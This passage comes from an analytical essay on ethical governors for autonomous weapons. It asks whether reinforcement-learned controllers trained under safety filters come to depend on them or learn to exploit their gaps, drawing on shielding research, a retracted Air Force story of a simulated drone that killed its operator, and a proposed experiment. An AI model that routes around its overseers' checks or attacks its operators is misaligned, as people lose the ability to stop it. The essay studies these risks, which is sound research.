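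Courts have disagreed about the "supply chain risk" label. A federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

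This reasoning is a problem for the operating-system proposal because an ethical substrate that the customer can't remove is a restriction encoded by the supplier. Under this ruling, a military customer might treat it as a reason not to buy. A supplier could reduce the risk by disclosing every rule and getting the customer to accept it in the contract, though the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's limits as disclosed contract terms.

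A governor that enforced only the laws of war would be compatible with "any lawful use". Arkin's is stricter than the law in places, such as its rule on cultural landmarks. If a contractor built in that rule, the Pentagon could object that it limited lawful operations. If the Pentagon's own lawyers wrote the rule, this dispute wouldn't arise, but they could later remove it. Hegseth's memorandum also requires that the department be able to replace system components without the main contractor's help. This is sensible for keeping software up to date, but it would also make a governor easier to replace.

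On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". If they are right, the ruling gives suppliers a reason to leave safeguards out before any customer asks.

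## What changes when the governed weapon learns

The two main views of Arkin's design differ on whether the software under the governor searches for ways to succeed. Arkin's behavioral controller doesn't, because it has no score to improve. Engineers building such a robot today might well train the controller by reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward.

Engineers call the trained controller a policy. It is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and puts out a command. During training it flies thousands of simulated missions, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the network's weights to raise the expected value of

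r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count more. Suppose the designers give a drone 10 points for each convoy it destroys, without telling it how to destroy them. If diving out of the sun destroys more convoys, the algorithm strengthens the weights that produced the dive. People chose the weights in Arkin's controller and could explain each one, but nobody individually chooses the weights of a learned policy.

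Freezing the network before anyone uses it does not remove the self-modification objection, because training can meet the objection's conditions first. The frozen policy, like Arkin's controller, gives the same output for the same input and plans nothing in flight. But if the simulation included the governor, the weights will reflect which commands went through and which did not. Training can therefore meet all four conditions, from representing the governor as an obstacle to finding a way past it.

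### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described such a search to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that relayed the refusals.

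The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military which the Air Force had never run. He still called it a "plausible outcome". An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

The story is therefore no evidence about how any machine behaves, but it is a good illustration of Omohundro's argument, since the drone responds to a penalty on one route by taking another. The outcome depends on two details that designers control. First, the drone must be free to fire when it hears nothing, because otherwise killing the operator or cutting the link earns no points. If every strike needed a "go" from the operator, destroying the tower would stop the drone from scoring. Second, the simulation must include the operator and the tower as things the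 drone can hit, and the drone must hit them at least once while exploring, or training has nothing to reinforce.

Arkin's governor is on board the weapon, so it would keep checking shots even if the weapon destroyed a communications tower. But the operator could no longer tell the weapon not to shoot. Capable AI agents acted outside their authorized scope in tests during 2026, so the general worry doesn't depend on Hamilton's drone.

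### What a filter does to training

The closest thing to Arkin's governor in current robotics is the runtime safety filter, which checks each command from a policy and replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this filter a shield and computes it in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safe behavior. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the policy's choice afterwards.

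Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a simple filter of the second kind for a robot moving among obstacles. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle and α (alpha) is a constant, the rule is:

speed toward the obstacle ≤ α × h

With α at 2, a robot half a meter from a wall may approach it at up to 1 meter per second, and a robot 10 centimeters away may approach at up to 0.2. If the policy outputs a faster approach, the filter replaces it with the closest velocity that obeys the rule.

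A theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, gives the best case for such devices. They call a filter perfect if it always returns an action after which the robot can stay safe, and never changes a safe action. Under a perfect filter, a robot that starts in a safe state never fails, whatever learning algorithm trains it and however it explores.

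The filter also does not lower the best score the robot can get with a safe policy. Safe policies pass through the filter unchanged, so they score the same with or without it. The filter makes any other policy behave like some safe policy, so no filtered policy can score higher than the best safe one.

For a learned controller, this is close to a complete answer to the objection. A controller that searches harder still can't get around a perfect filter, because every plan that leads to a failure contains a command that the filter replaces. But the proof assumes that somebody has listed the failures in advance, that the filter has accurate information about the robot's situation, and that the filter never changes. A robot can measure its distance to a wall, but it can't measure whether a man with a hoe is a fighter. And the filter won't prevent an artillery strike on coordinates that the drone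 radioed unless somebody has listed that strike as a failure.

The same reasoning is less reassuring when the filter has a gap. Training pushes a policy toward the highest score it can get under the actual filter, so if an unlawful attack gets through and earns points, the best policy will use it. Suppose a governor forbids attacks beside a hospital, but glare hides the hospital from its sensors on one approach out of 20. A fixed controller that arrives from all directions equally often would get an unlawful shot through 5% of the time. A policy in training earns points on that approach and none on the other 19, so it could learn to use it nearly every time, making unlawful shots up to 20 times as frequent even though the gap is the same size.

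Engineers who measured a governor's error rate with a fixed controller, as Arkin's team would have had to do, could therefore badly underestimate its error rate with a learned one. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter keeps learning alongside the policy during training. The theorem assumes an unchanging filter, so its guarantee doesn't automatically cover this method.

### Policies that lean on the filter

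Experiments with filters have mostly found something milder than exploitation. The policy leaves safety to the filter and never learns it. Yang and colleagues trained policies to cross a two-dimensional world full of obstacles, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts, with these success rates:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
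| Filter, plus a penalty for unsafe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not part of the comparison | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not part of the comparison | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than one trained without it. The filter had prevented collisions during training, so they never lowered the policy's reward, and the algorithm had nothing to correct. The penalty supplied that missing signal, which allowed Yang and colleagues to run a humanoid robot up real stairs without any filter.

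The US military had an early interest in this problem. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Nathaniel Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, one of whom works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They found that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter. In one setup, agents docking in two dimensions succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. Pendulum agents did equally well either way. Even among identically trained agents, some became dependent and others did not, depending on the random numbers that started the run.

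A penalty doesn't reliably stop agents from depending on the filter. In the three-dimensional version of the docking task, agents trained with a penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it, but in two dimensions they succeeded 73% of the time with it and 46% without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested penalties in a video game in which two snakes try to make each other crash. Some agents lost 100 points for every move that the shield blocked, the same penalty as for losing the game. With the shield switched off, an agent that had trained without one beat all the agents that had trained with one.

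The same shielding that makes training efficient can also leave an agent dependent on the shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal without an adversary catching it. The shielded agent learned the task, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little reward. The shielded agent was "freed to focus on learning the task" because it didn't have to work out by trial and error how to avoid the adversary, so it shouldn't be expected to avoid the adversary once the shield is gone.

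Disabling the governor on an armed robot is more dangerous if the robot's controller learns. Arkin's controller behaves the same with or without a governor, but a learned controller that trained under a governor might behave worse without it than one that trained with no governor at all. A commander who disabled the governor for one mission would be using a weapon that nobody had tested in that condition, unless the engineers had also run it in simulation with the governor off, as they should.

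### Learning to work with the filter, or past it

A policy that leans on the filter proposes unsafe commands that the filter stops, whereas one that exploited it would propose unsafe commands that the filter lets through. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of a filter under competitive pressure, in which four-legged robots played a touchdown game on a small field. A robot scored by reaching the opponent's line and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

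Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players with the filter in place. In simulated games between equal sides, these players won 76.5% of the time and finished 90% of games without a violation. The researchers also trained four kinds of players without the filter and added it afterwards. Those players became safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but won only 40% to 54% of their games. They kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them.

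In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four kinds of players by 10 to 22 points. A governor added to a finished weapon will likewise look like a handicap, which gives the owner a reason to remove it. Training the weapon with the governor in place removes the handicap, but it also gives the training algorithm many chances to find gaps in the governor.

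The players that trained with the filter still broke the rules in one game out of ten. In ten trials in each role against a human opponent, the real robot stayed safe in 80% of its attacks and 90% of its defenses. The filter is a learned approximation, and Wu and colleagues leave the theory of imperfect filters as an open question. Players that were given the same filter only after training had safe rates between 84.3% and 91.5%, so training with the filter doesn't seem to have made players less safe, and there is little sign that they learned to exploit its flaws.

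But the rules of the game gave them no reason to exploit it, because a robot that got past the filter and collided with its opponent lost. A weapon that earns points for destroyed targets loses nothing when it kills a farmer, unless its designers can detect the mistake in training and penalize it. The game therefore tests the case in which the reward discourages what the filter forbids, while the objection concerns the case in which it doesn't.

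Designers could try to make a learned policy work with its safety override by penalizing the policy for each command the override blocks. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026), which has co-authors from the US Naval Academy and the Naval Research Laboratory, tested this on controllers that balance poles and small drones. Each controller also chose how long to wait before its next update. It received a signal whenever the override had just stepped in, and lost 100 points each time. Removing the override shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, so the override seems to have let the controllers risk longer waits. Yet the controllers rarely triggered it. One that balanced a pole on a cart did so in 0.04% of cases, and those trained with a different algorithm never did.

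In a balancing task, a low count of overrides means the pole stayed up, because the override predicts the pole's angle directly. For a weapon, a penalty for blocked shots would reward not proposing unlawful attacks, but it would equally reward proposing them only where the governor won't recognize them, for instance from behind trees that hide a cemetery from the sensors, because both habits produce the same low count of blocked shots. To tell which habit they have trained, engineers must judge the attacks by something other than the governor's own evidence, such as the simulator's record of where the graves were.

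### The governors of 2026

Several recent designs put a governor over learned components, or build one out of them. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, a robot arm receives its task as a sentence, and a small language model, fine-tuned on a collection of everyday moral judgments, estimates the probability that the task is unethical. The governor then calculates a risk score:

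risk = 0.6 × P(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − highest class probability) + 0.2 × variance of the probabilities

If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. The second term is meant to make the governor more cautious when the model is unsure. But the variance is largest when the model is most certain, so the last two terms largely offset each other and the score mostly follows the model's first guess.

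That guess was right about 73% of the time. The model approved 419 of the 1,285 descriptions it should have flagged, nearly a third. Its error on unseen examples also rose during training, which suggests it was memorizing. The tests used written descriptions of simulated tasks and included no controller that adapted to the governor's refusals. Because the governor judges the description rather than the movement, a learned planner that wrote its own task descriptions could learn to get harmful tasks approved by describing them in harmless terms.

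*Mechanical Conscience* has the most direct link to Arkin. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, cite his governor and propose a filter that can sit on top of any policy. It picks the command u that minimizes

(u − u₀)² + η × Ψ(u)

where u₀ is the policy's proposal, Ψ (psi) measures how badly a command breaks the rules, and η (eta) sets how much that counts. They also define "mechanical guilt", a running total of violations. Arkin's guilt total disables weapons as it rises, while this one is mainly a signal for human overseers. Later violations count for less if the discount factor in the total is below 1. At 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 1% of what it would have added at the start, which is an odd property for guilt.

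A learning policy could exploit the filter, because the filter weighs violations against the policy's proposed command and sets no absolute limit on them. Suppose the rule allows commands up to 0, the penalty equals the size of the violation, and η is 2. If the policy proposes 3, the filter returns 2, which still breaks the rule. If the policy proposes 4, the filter returns 3. Training would probably teach the policy to exaggerate quickly, since proposing more is rewarded every time. The filter of Yang and colleagues would return 0 in both cases.

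Batzorig and colleagues didn't test their filter on a policy that learns, though they name a comparison with filtered reinforcement learning as a priority for later work. They simulated four agents crossing a shared space, each with a fixed controller that steers it straight toward its goal. The agents came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps without the filter, 17.9% with a version that checked each agent separately, and 2.4% with the full version. The full version also reduced the share of completed tasks from 96.4% to 91.5%. Similarly, a governor that examines only its own robot's commands could miss harm that several robots cause together.

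The GRACE architecture separates reasoning about norms from pursuing the task, so that people can read and contest the norms. This is much like Arkin's division between governor and controller. The separation helps an inspector see which rule applied, but it doesn't settle what a learned task component would do under those rules.

An older system, ETHAN, shows where such a division may be weak. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes it as a program that chooses among emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. A planner supplies the plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as the rules of the air. Researchers used an exhaustive software check to prove that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only if every other plan is worse.

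The proof covers ETHAN's choice but not the planner's labels. If designers replaced the planner with a learned one and rewarded it whenever ETHAN accepted a plan, training would favor plans with missing labels. The paper's proposed architecture would avoid this because separate components gather the evidence on each plan. Designers of governed weapons should require the same separation.

### Learned pilots

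Machine-learned controllers already fly fighter aircraft. In a simulated dogfighting contest that DARPA held in August 2020, a program that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The program relied on head-on gun attacks at close range, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The contest didn't enforce those rules, so the learned policy benefited from their absence, though it had no governor to get around.

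In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range maneuvers against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In 2025, Germany's Helsing and Sweden's Saab let an AI agent fly a Gripen E against another Gripen at long range, again with a pilot on board. The US Air Force flew its first two prototype drone wingmen the same year.

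In these tests the agents maneuvered but did not decide whether to kill anyone. Maneuvering is roughly the job of Arkin's behavioral controller, so engineers could in principle put a governor between such an agent and its weapons. The governor would then be restraining a policy that was rewarded in training for winning fights, and nobody has yet described testing that kind of controller under a governor like Arkin's.

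### Rules on learning in service

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This policy is stricter than Arkin's rule because it covers the whole weapon, not only its ethical components, but looser because it doesn't require, as Arkin did, that people be able to read what the machine has learned.

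Requiring a retest after each change should rule out most learning in flight, because nobody can retest a drone between two attacks. An onboard verifier like the one in Gordon's agents might retest small changes, but only if the testers trusted it.

China includes learning in its definition of the weapons it would restrict. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One is "evolution", which means that the weapon learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. The other four are lethality, a complete lack of human control, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, and indiscriminate effects. China said such a weapon should have all five, which makes the definition so narrow that an army could avoid it by adding an off switch.

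Arkin's adaptor wouldn't count as evolution, because it can only remove abilities. A policy whose weights engineers froze before deployment wouldn't count either. But the search that could find a gap in a governor happens mostly in training. A rule on learning after deployment narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, but it does little about a frozen policy that learned in simulation to attack out of the glare. Testers would catch that behavior only if their tests included glare.

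In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban could cover a frozen network as well as one that is still learning. Deciding how much understanding is sufficient would be hard, because engineers can often predict a network's usual behavior without being able to explain it.

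Governments have discussed these issues since 2017 in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful arms. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be binding. Even if the group agrees on these elements, states that want a binding rule on learning weapons would still have to negotiate one. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a rule.

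### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The dispute is over whether a controller that trains under a governor commits more unlawful attacks than one that doesn't adapt to it, which researchers can measure in simulation. They would need a simulated drone, a reward for destroyed targets, and a governor like Arkin's with known gaps built in, such as glare on one approach or a type of shrine missing from its map. The simulator would judge each attack by its own record of who and what was on the ground, so an unlawful attack would count even if the governor had allowed it.

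Four controllers would be enough:

| Controller | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Fixed, like Arkin's | How often a controller hits the gaps by chance |
| Learned without the governor, which is added for the test | Whether skill alone leads to more unlawful attacks |
| Learned under the governor | Whether training finds the gaps |
| Learned under the governor, with a penalty for each blocked shot | Whether the penalty teaches lawful conduct or concealment |

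If the objection applies to narrow weapons, the controllers that learned under the governor should commit clearly more unlawful attacks than the fixed one, and those attacks should cluster in the gaps. If the objection's critics are right, the rates should be about the same. To tell a rate of 1% from one of 3% with the usual statistical confidence, the researchers would need about 800 opportunities per controller. They should also repeat the training at least ten times with different random numbers, since Hamilton and colleagues found that chance alone could decide whether an agent became dependent.

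A second stage would test Omohundro's comparison of closing such gaps to whacking moles. The researchers would close the gaps the policies had found, train again, and count the new ones. If the count fell to nearly zero after a few rounds, a drone with a handful of actions would have few enough routes around the governor for engineers to check one by one. If each repair led to a new gap, they would have to limit what the controller could do or change what it was rewarded for. The experiment should include a radio link to a simulated artillery battery, because a policy can use that route even if the governor's perception has no flaws.

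A university laboratory could begin this work without an aircraft or a defense budget. Yang and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of their simulated robot in parallel for 1,500 training steps, and they published sample code for the obstacle course. The laboratory could start with that code, make one obstacle invisible to the filter from one side, and reward the robot for driving through it.
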